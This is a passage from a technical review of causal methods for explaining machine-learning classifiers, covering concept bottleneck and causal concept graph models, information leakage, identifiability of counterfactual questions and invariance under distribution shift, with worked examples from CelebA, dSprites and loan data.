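| Feature ∘→ prediction | The feature is a cause, or something unlabelled affects both, or both |
| No link | No remaining association once the right labelled features are held fixed |

Sani and colleagues tried this on 5,000 artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. The network learned to predict a label that depended only on vertical bars and circles. Horizontal bars and circles made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were correlated with the label without affecting it. The researchers then left circles off the list of features, as a real analyst might. FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause and correctly concluded that something missing from the list linked rectangles to the prediction.

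Horizontal bars made it possible to test whether rectangles affect the prediction. Horizontal bars make rectangles more common, so if rectangles affected the prediction, horizontal bars would too. But among images with the same vertical-bar status, horizontal bars have no relationship with the label. A relationship appears only when the images also all have a rectangle, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar is more likely to come with a circle, and circles do affect the label. Assuming that effects don't happen to cancel out exactly, this pattern rules out rectangles as the cause and fits a hidden cause of both rectangles and predictions.

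On real photographs, FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as possible causes of a bird classifier's output. LIME and SHAP could only highlight parts of the image, which doesn't separate a wing's shape from its pattern. For a pneumonia classifier, FCI picked out three findings that doctors associate with the disease: fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and "infiltration". Sani and colleagues call this reassuring, but the dataset had only 239 X-rays, and the comparison images came from patients whose reports listed no findings. All seven findings they considered could therefore appear only in the pneumonia group, so it is less impressive that FCI linked some of them to the classifier's output.

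There was also no correct answer to check these results against. Sani and colleagues suggest testing them by generating realistic altered images, which would bring back the problem of making good edits. When the data can't rule out hidden common causes, the method may return only the ambiguous link. Sani and colleagues published the method in a journal in 2025 and emphasized that it only needs to query the black box, but it also needs labelled features. It doesn't examine the network's internals.

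### From a graph of the model to a graph of the world

Buijsman warns in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that a causal graph extracted from an accurate predictor may not be true of the world. The paper's example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk because the hospitals in the data sent them straight to intensive care. A graph extracted from this model would correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would be wrong and dangerous to conclude that asthma itself reduces the risk of death.

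Adding intensive care to the model's inputs might help, but Buijsman doesn't expect it to solve the general problem, because an ordinary predictor doesn't represent how its inputs affect each other. He also gives the example of a climate model that predicts well but violates the conservation of energy. A graph extracted from that model would violate it too. He therefore treats extracted graphs as candidate explanations that scientists can refine through experiments on the world.

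As with the eyeball in the brain scan, the graph is still useful for auditing. Before a hospital uses the pneumonia model to decide which patients to send home, it urgently needs to know that asthma lowers the model's risk score.

Buijsman is also reluctant to say that a model's input "causes" its output, because philosophers usually classify software as an abstract object, like a number, and abstract objects don't cause anything. He accepts that the output depends on the input in a way that lets us ask what would happen if the input were different, which is enough for the mathematics to work. The worry matters little in practice for a model in use, because it runs on a physical computer, and changing what someone types into that computer changes the output.

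## Predictors with a causal graph built in

A bank could do without a surrogate by making its predictions with a structural causal model, so that the equations behind each score also explain it. This is fairly easy when the inputs are quantities such as income, but harder when they are the pixels of a photograph, because an equation about one pixel explains very little. The usual solution is to have a neural network estimate named concepts from the image and to base the prediction on those.

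### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised in 2020, has two parts. An encoder g turns the input x into estimates of the concepts, such as "has whiskers" and "has a tail", and a head f turns the estimates into a prediction, such as "cat":

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The head is often linear, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction. If a doctor sees that the encoder has missed a symptom, they can correct that concept and run the head again.

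Developers need training examples labelled with the concepts as well as the answer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to use them. Developers can train the two parts separately on the true labels, train the encoder first and then the head on its estimates, or train both at once to minimize

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the prediction).

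With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary black box.

A standard concept bottleneck model has arrows from every concept to the prediction but none between concepts. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from smoking and various health conditions. If someone changes "smokes" to "no", the health conditions stay the same. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, make the same complaint about corrections, which typically overwrite one concept without changing the model's estimates of the others.

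### Concepts that affect one another

Causal concept graph models, which Dominici and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, also begin with an encoder, but they learn arrows between the concepts. The thing to be predicted is just another concept in the graph. To process a photograph, the model works as follows:

1. The encoder computes two vectors (lists of numbers) for each concept, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent.
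2. For concepts with no arrows into them, a small network estimates from these vectors the probability p that the concept is present.
3. The model blends each concept's two vectors into one, p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.
4. It passes the blended vectors along the arrows. Each concept further down has its own equation, which computes its probability from the vectors of its direct causes. The model then blends that concept's vectors and continues until it reaches the end of the graph.

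During training, the model doesn't yet know which way the arrows should run, so it learns to predict every concept from all the others, using their true labels. It gives each possible arrow a weight and drops the arrows whose weights are too small. It also has to avoid loops, since a concept can't be computed from itself. The penalty for loops is

Tr[(I + (β/k) × A²)ᵏ] − k,

where k is the number of concepts, A² is the table of arrow weights with each weight squared, β is a constant, I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the diagonal. The diagonal records routes that lead from a concept back to itself. With two concepts and β = 1, the penalty comes to a²b²/2, where a and b are the weights of the arrows in the two directions, so it disappears only when at least one arrow does.

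One of the test datasets was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that people have labelled with attributes. The rules that the model learned included these:

heavy makeup ← smiling and high cheekbones
attractive ← heavy makeup
wearing lipstick ← attractive
male ← no lipstick and no heavy makeup

These show correlations the model has picked up from the photographs, not facts about people. Dominici and colleagues say they reflect known biases in the dataset.

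### What an analyst can check

In the learned graph, no chain of arrows leads from "male" to "wearing lipstick". An analyst can therefore conclude, without running the model, that overriding its value for "male" will not change its value for "wearing lipstick" in any photograph. A surrogate could support a conclusion about every input only if it reproduced the model exactly, like the trees that Vidal and colleagues extracted from random forests.

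The analyst can also work out what an intervention will do. Setting do(attractive = 1) removes the arrow from "heavy makeup" to "attractive". The values for "wearing lipstick" and then for "male" may change, but those for smiling, cheekbones and makeup will not. Every route from "smiling" to "wearing lipstick" passes through "attractive", so fixing "attractive" stops changes to "smiling" from reaching "wearing lipstick". Dominici and colleagues call this blocking, and suggest using it to remove biases from a model.

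They measured how much of one concept's effect on another remained after blocking. For comparison, they did the same with concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models, which use pairs of vectors like those above but have no graph. The accuracies below are averages over all the concepts, including the one being predicted. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

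| Model | Accuracy, CelebA | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Effect left after blocking, CelebA | Effect left after blocking, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 79.55% | 94.85% | n/a | n/a |
| Concept bottleneck | 79.00% | 92.17% | 98% | 100% |
| Concept embedding | 79.17% | 92.04% | 106% | 100% |
| Causal concept graph, learned in training | 78.23% | 93.32% | 0% | 0% |
| Causal concept graph, found beforehand by an algorithm | 78.42% | too slow to compute | 0% | n/a |

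The zeros confirm that the software works as designed, since blocking deletes the connection and any other result would have been a bug. The figures near 100% are also unsurprising, because each concept in the other models has its own arrow to the prediction, and fixing a different concept doesn't remove that arrow. On CelebA, the model with the learned graph also had very little to block. Its average effect before blocking was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 5.58 in the concept bottleneck model.

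*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a later design and a more demanding test. In the test, a hypothetical hiring manager favours attractive applicants, so attractiveness affects who counts as "qualified", which in turn affects who should be hired. After the researchers fixed "qualified", attractiveness still had an effect of 11.8 percentage points in one concept bottleneck model and 21.9 in another, but none in theirs. However, if "qualified" has the same value for everyone, the model can't use legitimate differences in qualifications either.

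The learned-graph model's accuracy is good but usually lower than a black box's. Dominici and colleagues suggest that staying within one percentage point of a black box would count as competitive. The model missed that threshold by less than a point on three of their four datasets, although on CIFAR-10 it beat both of the other concept-based designs.

The graph helps most when someone corrects the model's mistakes. The researchers degraded the CelebA images so that the models made more errors, then replaced some of the estimated concepts with the true ones. Seven corrections raised a causal concept graph model's accuracy on the remaining concepts by about 15 percentage points. The other designs needed all the concepts corrected for a similar gain. But the model treats a correction as an intervention, when it is actually new information about the person. If a doctor corrected "lung cancer"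 to "yes", a model with an arrow from smoking to cancer would update only the concepts downstream of cancer and leave its estimate of smoking unchanged, even though the diagnosis makes smoking more likely.

### Information that bypasses the concepts

These checks cover changes to the model's values for named concepts, but not everything that the photograph contributes. When an analyst sets "attractive" to 1, the model passes that concept's c⁺ vector, which the encoder computed from the photograph, to the equation for lipstick. The vector can differ between two people who both have "attractive" set to 1, and nothing prevents it from also indicating whether the face is a man's. So the model's estimate for lipstick could depend heavily on the person's sex even though "male" is not an ancestor of "wearing lipstick".

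Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that one kind, task leakage, occurs when a model's representation of a concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. The model may learn to encode clues about the spread in its estimate of the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly overwrite these clues, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

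Parisini and colleagues show that concept embedding models let an arbitrary amount of information reach the prediction this way, as long as one can also tell from the vectors whether the concept is present. Causal concept graph models use the same kind of vectors, and two results suggest that they leak too. On a synthetic dataset, accuracy was 85.0% with all the relevant concepts and 85.5% with only a tenth of them. A model that predicts equally well without 90% of the relevant concepts is evidently getting the information from somewhere else. Dominici and colleagues present this as a strength, which it is for accuracy.

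The other result comes from dSprites, a set of simple drawings of hearts and squares. In the version they used, hearts on the right are large and everything else is small, while hearts at the top are red and everything else is blue. The learned graph predicts shape from size and colour from shape. Suppose that both shapes and all positions are equally common. A quarter of the objects are then large, and all of those are hearts, but a third of the small objects are hearts too. A rule that sees only size can get the shape right at most 75% of the time, and the same goes for guessing colour from shape. Even if the model were perfect on the other four concepts, its average accuracy could not exceed

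(4 × 100% + 2 × 75%) / 6 = 91.7%.

The reported accuracy was 99.44%. The vectors almost certainly account for the difference. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that their printed rules give only the most common prediction for each combination of concepts, and that other information from the image can change individual predictions.

Parisini and colleagues point out that a concept bottleneck model can't leak, by definition, if its encoder and head are trained separately and the encoder passes on only a 0 or 1 for each concept. But such a model can lose a lot of accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that removing some concepts from a small medical dataset cut a concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 71.2% to 56.0%. The paper's own model fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%, because it carries extra information from the input alongside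 the concepts. Each of its equations is a weighted sum, but a neural network computes new weights for every input, so an equation that describes the model on one input may not describe it on another.

Another approach is to measure how much a model relies on information that bypasses its named concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, call any such route a "sidechannel". They replace its contents with something unrelated to the input, and the score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same. When they trained models purely for accuracy, the scores were low, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information needed. Adding a penalty for using the sidechannel raised the scores, often with little loss of accuracy. On CelebA, one type of model had an accuracy of 84.75% with the penalty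 and 84.94% without it.

A readable head can make the problem worse. For example, a linear head can't compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so a model with such a head has to get that answer through the sidechannel. An analyst would then see a simple equation whose most important input is unlabeled.

Arrows between concepts don't by themselves cause leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing a model's concept estimates with the true values. If the head relies on what the concepts mean, its accuracy shouldn't fall. A model that represented dependencies between concepts passed this test and a second one, while a design whose head takes continuous concept scores as input leaked strongly.

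Some extra information is also legitimate. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested their method on a driving game with the concepts "left", "right" and "straight", which can't specify how far to turn the wheel. They represent each concept with a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how. They then train the model to meet three conditions:

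- switching on a concept that is absent from the scene should not change the output,
- the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output, and
- the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the model's actual output.

A list of active concepts can hide which ones a prediction depends on. A bird classifier might report "red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest. Measuring each concept's effect on the prediction addresses this problem. Rountree and colleagues train the concepts as a wrapper around a fixed, existing network, and they state that the effects they measure belong to the wrapper. These effects don't show how the original network would have reached its decision. The direction of a concept's vector could also still contain things that the concept's name doesn't suggest.

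### The model's arrows and the world's

Even without leakage, the arrows would only describe how the model makes its inferences. In the dSprites drawings, shape helps determine size, but the learned arrow runs from size to shape. On CelebA, the graph learned in training has an arrow from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", while in the graph an algorithm found in the same data, that arrow is reversed. The models using these two graphs differ in accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points.

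The choice of graph matters for what-if questions. Dominici and colleagues give an example in which a model first describes a person as unattractive and without makeup. After an intervention that adds lipstick, the values for "attractive" and "heavy makeup" both change to yes. This fits the algorithm's graph, but under the graph learned in training, lipstick could not have affected either value. Each answer can correctly describe its own model, but neither is evidence about how lipstick affects anyone's looks. Dominici and colleagues suggest training several models and choosing one whose graph has the desired properties, such as fairness.

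*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* aims for a graph that is also true of the world. The method uses an algorithm to propose arrows from the data, and a language model with access to relevant documents to settle the arrows that the data leave open. On synthetic datasets with known graphs, the number of mistaken arrows ranged from 1 in a graph with 8 true arrows to 22 in a graph with 66. The standard concept bottleneck layout had 11 and 117 mistakes on the same two datasets. The model was about as accurate with the learned graph as with the true one, so a developer could not have noticed the mistakes by checking its predictions.

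Chen and Zhao instead assume that someone supplies the correct graph, that the concepts are sufficient for the task and that no hidden factor affects two of them. Their model turns the graph into a circuit that calculates the effects of interventions exactly. Its prediction after a correction is still approximate, because it combines the circuit's result with what a neural network extracts from the image, and nobody knows how the intervention would have changed the image.

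### Graphs that experts can edit

With tables of data, developers can avoid the encoder altogether. Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, start with a network that learns to predict each column of a table from the others. They measure the strength of the arrow from column i to column k as

wᵢₖ = √(Σⱼ θᵢⱼₖ²),

where the θs are the weights that connect input i to the first layer of the part of the network that predicts k. Where two columns have arrows in both directions, they keep the stronger one, and they discard any arrow below a threshold. Experts look at the resulting graph and delete arrows that make no sense. The software then sets the corresponding weights to zero, trains the network again and shows the experts the new graph, until they have no more objections.

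If all the weights from an input are zero, that part of the network cannot use it. No image encoder can undermine this guarantee, but it covers only direct use of the input. If experts removed the arrow from sex to income in the Adult census data, the network might still get information about sex from the "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

Russo and Toni tried the method on the Adult dataset. The first graph had some odd arrows, including ones from income to age and sex. Deleting the arrows into age, sex, race and native country reduced the number of arrows from 46 to 30 and had no effect on how well the network predicted income. This is not very impressive, because none of the deleted arrows pointed at income and they affected only how the network reconstructed the other columns.

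A comparison with the unrestricted network, which had 210 arrows, is more informative. With 20,000 training examples, the edited network scored 0.86 and the unrestricted one 0.76 on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. Results on other datasets were mixed. On a credit dataset, a network with 85 arrows instead of 552 scored 0.79 against 0.80. On California house prices, the restricted network did better with small samples but had a higher error with 20,000 examples (1.02 against 0.66). No experts took part in any of these tests. The researchers applied common-sense rules to the Adult dataset themselves, and otherwise chose the threshold that gave the best predictions. That procedure can find a graph that predicts well, but it doesn't test whether the arrows are right.

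causaLens sells a product along similar lines. According to causaLens' *CausalNet*, the software is a structural causal model for tables and time series, and users can inspect every function it learns. They can also choose the type of function for each arrow and impose what they know about the subject, which the company says will "guarantee known and predictable outcomes". The page includes no test results.

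For a bank with typed applications, much of this is plausible. The bank could require that a score never falls when income rises, and check the functions to confirm this. It could also prove that an input with no path to the score has no effect on it. How much people would understand depends on the functions the bank chooses. CausalNet can fit non-linear relationships using PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. If the function on an arrow is a neural network, a user can inspect it but may not understand it. The "outcomes" that causaLens can guarantee are the model's outputs, not the applicants' repayments.

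## Which what-if questions have a single answer

Dominici and colleagues trained two models on the same photographs to nearly the same accuracy, and the models' graphs implied different answers about what adding lipstick would change. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, turned this kind of disagreement into a test. They take a class of models, such as all classifiers that use a certain list of features, and ask whether the data leave only one possible answer to a what-if question. If so, they call the class "causally interpretable" for that question. Formally, this means that for any two models M₁ and M₂ in the class,

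if P₁(V, X, Ŷ) = P₂(V, X, Ŷ), then Q₁ = Q₂,

where V stands for the concepts that people have labelled, X for the photograph, Ŷ for the prediction and Q for the answer to the question. Statisticians would say that Q is identifiable, or fixed uniquely by the available evidence and assumptions.

Here, a "model" M includes more than the classifier. It contains a structural causal model of how people come to have their features and how those features produce a photograph, with the classifier as the last equation. Two models can therefore contain the same classifier and differ only in their assumptions about faces. The definition does not depend on whether a person can follow the classifier's calculations.

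### The man who might not have smiled

In Hwang and colleagues' running example, a classifier labels faces as attractive or not, and the concepts are smiling, high cheekbones and gender. Smiling affects the cheekbones, which are high in 60% of people who smile and 30% of people who don't. One photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones, and the classifier labels him attractive. The what-if question is whether it would still have labeled him attractive if he had not smiled.

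Suppose first that the classifier works from pixels. Imagine that everyone in the data smiles exactly when they are at a party, and that the party lights are visible in the background. One classifier looks at the mouth and another looks at the lights, so they agree on every photograph. If the man had stood at the same party without smiling, the first would have rejected him and the second would still have called him attractive. (The original example has an unnamed background factor instead of lights.)

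Hwang and colleagues prove that pixel-based classifiers never qualify, whatever the causal graph of the concepts and whichever concept the question changes. Their proof splits the answer into two factors:

Σ P(Ŷ | photograph x′) × P(the photograph is x but would have been x′),

where the sum runs over every possible photograph x′. Anyone who has the classifier can find the first factor by running it on x′. The second factor concerns the man, the party and the camera, and existing photographs don't determine it. A ten-line program that reads pixels fails the test for the same reason as a network with a billion weights.

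A concept bottleneck model, which predicts from named concepts, can't look at the lights. But suppose it calls a face attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. Without the smile, the prediction depends on whether the man's cheekbones would still have been high, and two accounts of faces fit the data equally well:

- Whether someone's cheekbones are high when they smile has no bearing on whether they are high when they don't. The man's chance of having high cheekbones without the smile is then 30%, the same as anyone's.
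- Only 60% of people have the right bone structure. Their cheekbones are always high when they smile, and half of them have high cheekbones even when they don't. The man must be one of the 60%, so his chance is 50%.

The classifier is the same in both cases. Even an experiment where we told randomly chosen people to stop smiling would not show which case is true, because 30% of them would have high cheekbones either way.

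*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) deals with causal quantities like this one, which the data narrow down but don't determine exactly. If nothing hidden affects both smiling and cheekbones, between 0% and 30% of people have high cheekbones whether or not they smile. The man belongs to the 60% whose cheekbones are high when they smile, so the chance that his would stay high if he didn't smile is between 0% and 50%. If we also assume that smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones, that chance is exactly 50%.

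### Which features a classifier may use

The man's gender doesn't cause this difficulty, because it would be the same without the smile and we can see it in the real photograph. If a classifier labels a face attractive when the person is smiling or is a woman, it would not have labeled him attractive without the smile, whichever account of his cheekbones is correct.

Hwang and colleagues prove a general rule. Let T be the features that the classifier uses, W the features that the question changes, and ND(W) the features that W does not affect, directly or through others. The class of classifiers that use T gives a single answer if and only if

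T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W).

In other words, the classifier may use the features being changed and anything they don't affect, but none of their other descendants in the causal graph. When the rule holds, the answer is

P(Ŷ after the change | x) = Σₜ P(Ŷ | t, with W set to its new value) × P(t | x),

where t runs over the possible values of the features. Suppose an encoder gives a 20% chance that a face is a woman's, and the classifier gives unsmiling women a 0.7 chance of being labelled attractive and unsmiling men 0.4. The answer to "what if this person had not smiled?" is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46.

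The largest permitted set of features is everything except those descendants. For several questions, it is the set of features permitted for all of them. Each additional question can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it, and removing features can't raise the best achievable accuracy. A bank that wants a single answer to "what if this applicant had earned more?" would have to ignore home ownership, savings and debts if income affects them, although all three may help to predict repayment. But if hair colour affects no other feature, the developer can allow questions about it without removing any features.

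A more specific question can also avoid the problem. "What if he had not smiled and his cheekbones had been low?" has a single answer even for a classifier that uses all three concepts, because the question includes the missing value.

To apply the rule, developers need only a list of what the changed feature affects, not the whole causal graph. For smiling, they don't need to know how age affects hair colour or what hidden factors link gender and smiling. But some mistakes in the list are more serious than others. A developer who wrongly believes that smiling affects hair colour loses a useful feature, whereas one who forgets that it affects cheekbones will get a precise answer with no justification.

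### Digits, bars and celebrities

To test the rule, Hwang and colleagues generated 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. High digits usually cause a bar to appear. Colour is correlated with the digit, but neither affects the other. The label depends on the digit, the bar, the colour and some noise. Because the researchers wrote the equations for these relationships, they could calculate the true answer to each what-if question.

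Four classifiers used different sets of features. The one that used all three (digit, bar and colour) was the most accurate, but its estimates of the effect of changing the digit were far from the truth. The formula changes the digit and keeps the bar, but replacing a high digit with a low one would usually have removed the bar too. The classifiers that ignored the bar estimated this effect correctly. All four were right about the effect of changing the colour, which affects neither the digit nor the bar.

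The best accuracy any classifier could reach, calculated from the equations, is 90% with all three features, 85% with the digit and colour, and 69% with the digit alone. Leaving out the bar to get a single answer about the digit therefore lowers the best possible accuracy by about five percentage points here. The loss would be larger if the bar carried more information that the other features lacked, and zero if it carried none.

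The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and assumed that smiling affects cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. A classifier that used only smiling and gender consistently predicted that a smile would make people more attractive. Classifiers that also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, often did not. Hwang and colleagues note that the first result agrees with common sense, but this is weak evidence. With only two yes-or-no features, a smile can have just two effects on the prediction, one for men and one for women, so consistency is easy to achieve. A classifier that consistently predicted that smiles make people less attractive would satisfy the definition just as well. The predictions also can't be checked against a true answer, since nobody knows the equations behind real faces.

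The theorem assumes that the classifier receives only the named features. Hwang and colleagues trained the encoder and classifier together, which can let other information leak through. They also acknowledge that errors in recognizing the features carry over into the answers.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

More photographs would not have settled the what-if question about the smiling man. This is typical, because by the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, lower-level data leave some higher-level questions open in almost all structural causal models. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

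They illustrate the gap between seeing and doing with a treatment that half of patients receive. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. The obvious explanation is that the treatment does nothing. But the records would look the same if there were four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Gets the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
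| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | Yes |

Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%. All of the benefit goes to type 4, whom nobody treats, so we could detect it with an experiment but not from records, however many we had. In Pearl's commercial example, a shop can't predict from sales data alone what will happen if it doubles its price, because customers may behave differently in response.

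Bareinboim and colleagues stress that, despite the theorem, researchers can often answer higher-level questions by combining data with assumptions, such as a causal graph. Hwang and colleagues' rule is an example, with the list of descendants as the assumption. Yang and Bareinboim explain that stronger assumptions let researchers answer more questions but are harder, and sometimes impossible, to test.

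Yang and Bareinboim also show that experiments can answer some questions at the top level. For example, researchers can use a procedure called counterfactual randomization to estimate how a new diet would affect people who would naturally have followed a different one. But no randomized experiment can measure how many people would have one outcome under treatment and the opposite outcome without it. The question about the smiling man is of this kind, because it asks how one person's cheekbones would look both with and without a smile.

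### Does every explanation need the true causal model?

Karimi makes the much broader claim that the true structural causal model is both sufficient and necessary for explaining AI. The six questions in his theorems are:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do its internal mechanisms work?
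5. Why did it make this decision?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

Sufficiency follows almost by definition, and necessity follows from the assumption that the six questions can tell any two models apart. Even if that assumption holds, a wrong model may give its wrong answer to a question that nobody asked. An auditor who is completely wrong about the housing market can still work out how a bank's model responds to the home ownership entry.

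The theorems also assume a known set of variables. Karimi refers to "the unique true" causal model, but later accepts that no single division of the world into variables is correct for every purpose. A doctor might want an explanation in terms of symptoms, and a biochemist one in terms of proteins. If both have accurate models, it is unclear which one an explanation has to match. Karimi suggests looking for concepts at a level of detail that suits the audience, which is sensible but means that the model an explanation has to match depends on who is asking.

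Another assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders. Someone who already had the complete model would not need this assumption, since Bareinboim and colleagues' definition allows hidden factors to affect several variables at once, but it matters when learning the model from data. Karimi points out that an unobserved common cause can make an algorithm draw an arrow between two variables when neither affects the other. In lending, this could happen with income and home ownership if parents' wealth affects both but isn't recorded.

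Karimi defends the true causal model as an ideal, comparing it to the Bayes optimal classifier, the most accurate classifier possible for a given problem. Researchers rarely have that classifier either, but they find it useful as a limit to approach. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can use held-out data to tell which of two classifiers is more accurate, but they need experiments or outside knowledge to tell which of two causal models is closer to the truth if both fit the data equally well.

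### Questions about the program

Many questions about a model can be answered without a model of the world. Karimi argues in his proof that records of inputs and outputs are not enough to answer question 3, because of possible confounding, reverse causation and feedback. These problems affect someone who has only a log of a bank's past decisions, but someone who can run the bank's software avoids them by choosing the inputs.

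Pearl notes that we can't repeat an experiment on the same patients without the drug they received. We can rerun software with a change, using the same random seed if it has one. Karimi can reply that a program's own equations are also a causal model, which is how he treats neural networks. Read that way, his claim is true of software, but it is not a reason to find out what causes what among borrowers.

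On their conference poster, Hwang and colleagues write that standard models "cannot answer their own counterfactual" questions. This makes the difficulty sound like a defect of the classifier. Yet in the loan market, even the rule "approve homeowners", which anyone can read in a second, fails their test for the question "what if this applicant had earned more?", because income may affect home ownership. Consider a low-income renter whom the bank has refused:

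| Question | What we need | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the model approve if the application said "owner"? | The model | Yes |
| Would it approve if the application listed a higher income and nothing else changed? | The model | No |
| Would it approve if the applicant really earned more? | The model and the effect of income on ownership | 89–100% likely if income causes ownership; no if they only share a cause |
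| Would the applicant repay if they really earned more? | The effect of income on repayment | 90% likely |

The third row gives a range because the records don't show whether the few people who would own a home on a low income would also own one on a high income. The range holds if nothing hidden affects both income and ownership. The first two answers are exact, and would be just as easy to get if the bank replaced its rule with a neural network.

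Applicants often care about the third row. Karimi criticizes explanations such as "if your education level were higher, your loan would be approved" for treating features as though people could change them one at a time. Getting a degree takes years and tends to affect salary, so the new application will differ from the first in several ways. Advice about what to do therefore needs a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, even if only an approximate one.

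An analyst who can run a program still has to work out which inputs to try. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three coloured digits, in which each digit's hue tracked its size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures, but when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the classifiers' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as a rule based on hue would have.

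Khanzadeh and colleagues start with a set of candidate explanations of what a network responds to, all of which fit the unedited pictures. Their algorithm picks an edit on which the candidates disagree, runs the network on the edited picture, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no permitted edit within a chosen size limit would separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was in the original set, all the remaining candidates correctly predict the network's response to every such edit, including untried ones. The algorithm used 13.6 edits per picture on average.

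The remaining candidate explanations may still describe different internals, because an interpretable account need not be the only one, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns. If the candidates don't include the true explanation, the guarantee can also fail undetected. This happened when a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty random checks exposed only 69% of the false guarantees.

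## Whether causal predictors hold up when conditions change

A bank's model may have to work in a new region or during a recession. Researchers call any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on a "distribution shift". causaLens promises that a causal model's behaviour is predictable under such shifts. The academic argument for this relies on invariance. If the direct causes of an outcome continue to produce it in the same way, a predictor that uses only those causes remains correct about that process, whatever else changes.

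### What invariance guarantees

Consider two rules for the loan market. One predicts that high earners will repay and low earners will default, and it is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. The other predicts that homeowners will repay and renters will default, and it is right 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 66% of the time. Neither is a good way to run a bank, since predicting that everyone repays is also right 70% of the time, but they react differently to shifts:

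| What changes | Income rule | Ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 66% |
| Ownership becomes independent of income (half still own) | 70% | 50% |
| Repayment among high earners falls to 60% | 55% | 54% |
| The share of high earners falls from a half to a quarter | 60% | 58% |

The second row is the case that advocates of causal prediction have in mind. In the third row, the link between income and repayment has changed, so using a true cause gives no protection. In the fourth row, the causal relationship is intact, since high earners still repay 90% of the time and low earners 50%. But the model's overall accuracy falls, because the income rule is less accurate for low earners and there are now more of them. Invariance keeps the repayment rate at each income level fixed, but overall accuracy can change with the mix of incomes.

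Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write the guarantee as

error of the causal predictor on the new data ≤ min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where θ stands for a predictor's settings, ℓ is the loss for each prediction, and Q runs over every distribution that someone could create by intervening on the features. In words, the causal predictor's error is never higher than the lowest worst-case error that any predictor can achieve. This requires the features to include all the direct causes of the outcome, and the new conditions to leave the mechanism behind the outcome alone.

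A predictor with the best worst case can still lose in ordinary cases. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give a simplified example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus noise, with every noise term having a variance of 1. In the new population, one symptom reads higher by t for reasons unrelated to the disease. The mean squared errors are:

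| Features used | Error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Both causes and both symptoms | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all the features works best until the shift, t, reaches about 1.2, and it beats using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4. Even for large shifts, the best set of features includes a symptom, which is an effect of the disease. A feature's usefulness under a shift depends on whether its relationship with the outcome is stable, and features that aren't causes can also have stable relationships with the outcome.

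### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant causal prediction, which the statistician Jonas Peters and colleagues published in 2016, uses data from several environments to search for the direct causes of an outcome. It tests whether the outcome depends on each set of features in the same way in every environment, then keeps only the features common to all the sets that pass.

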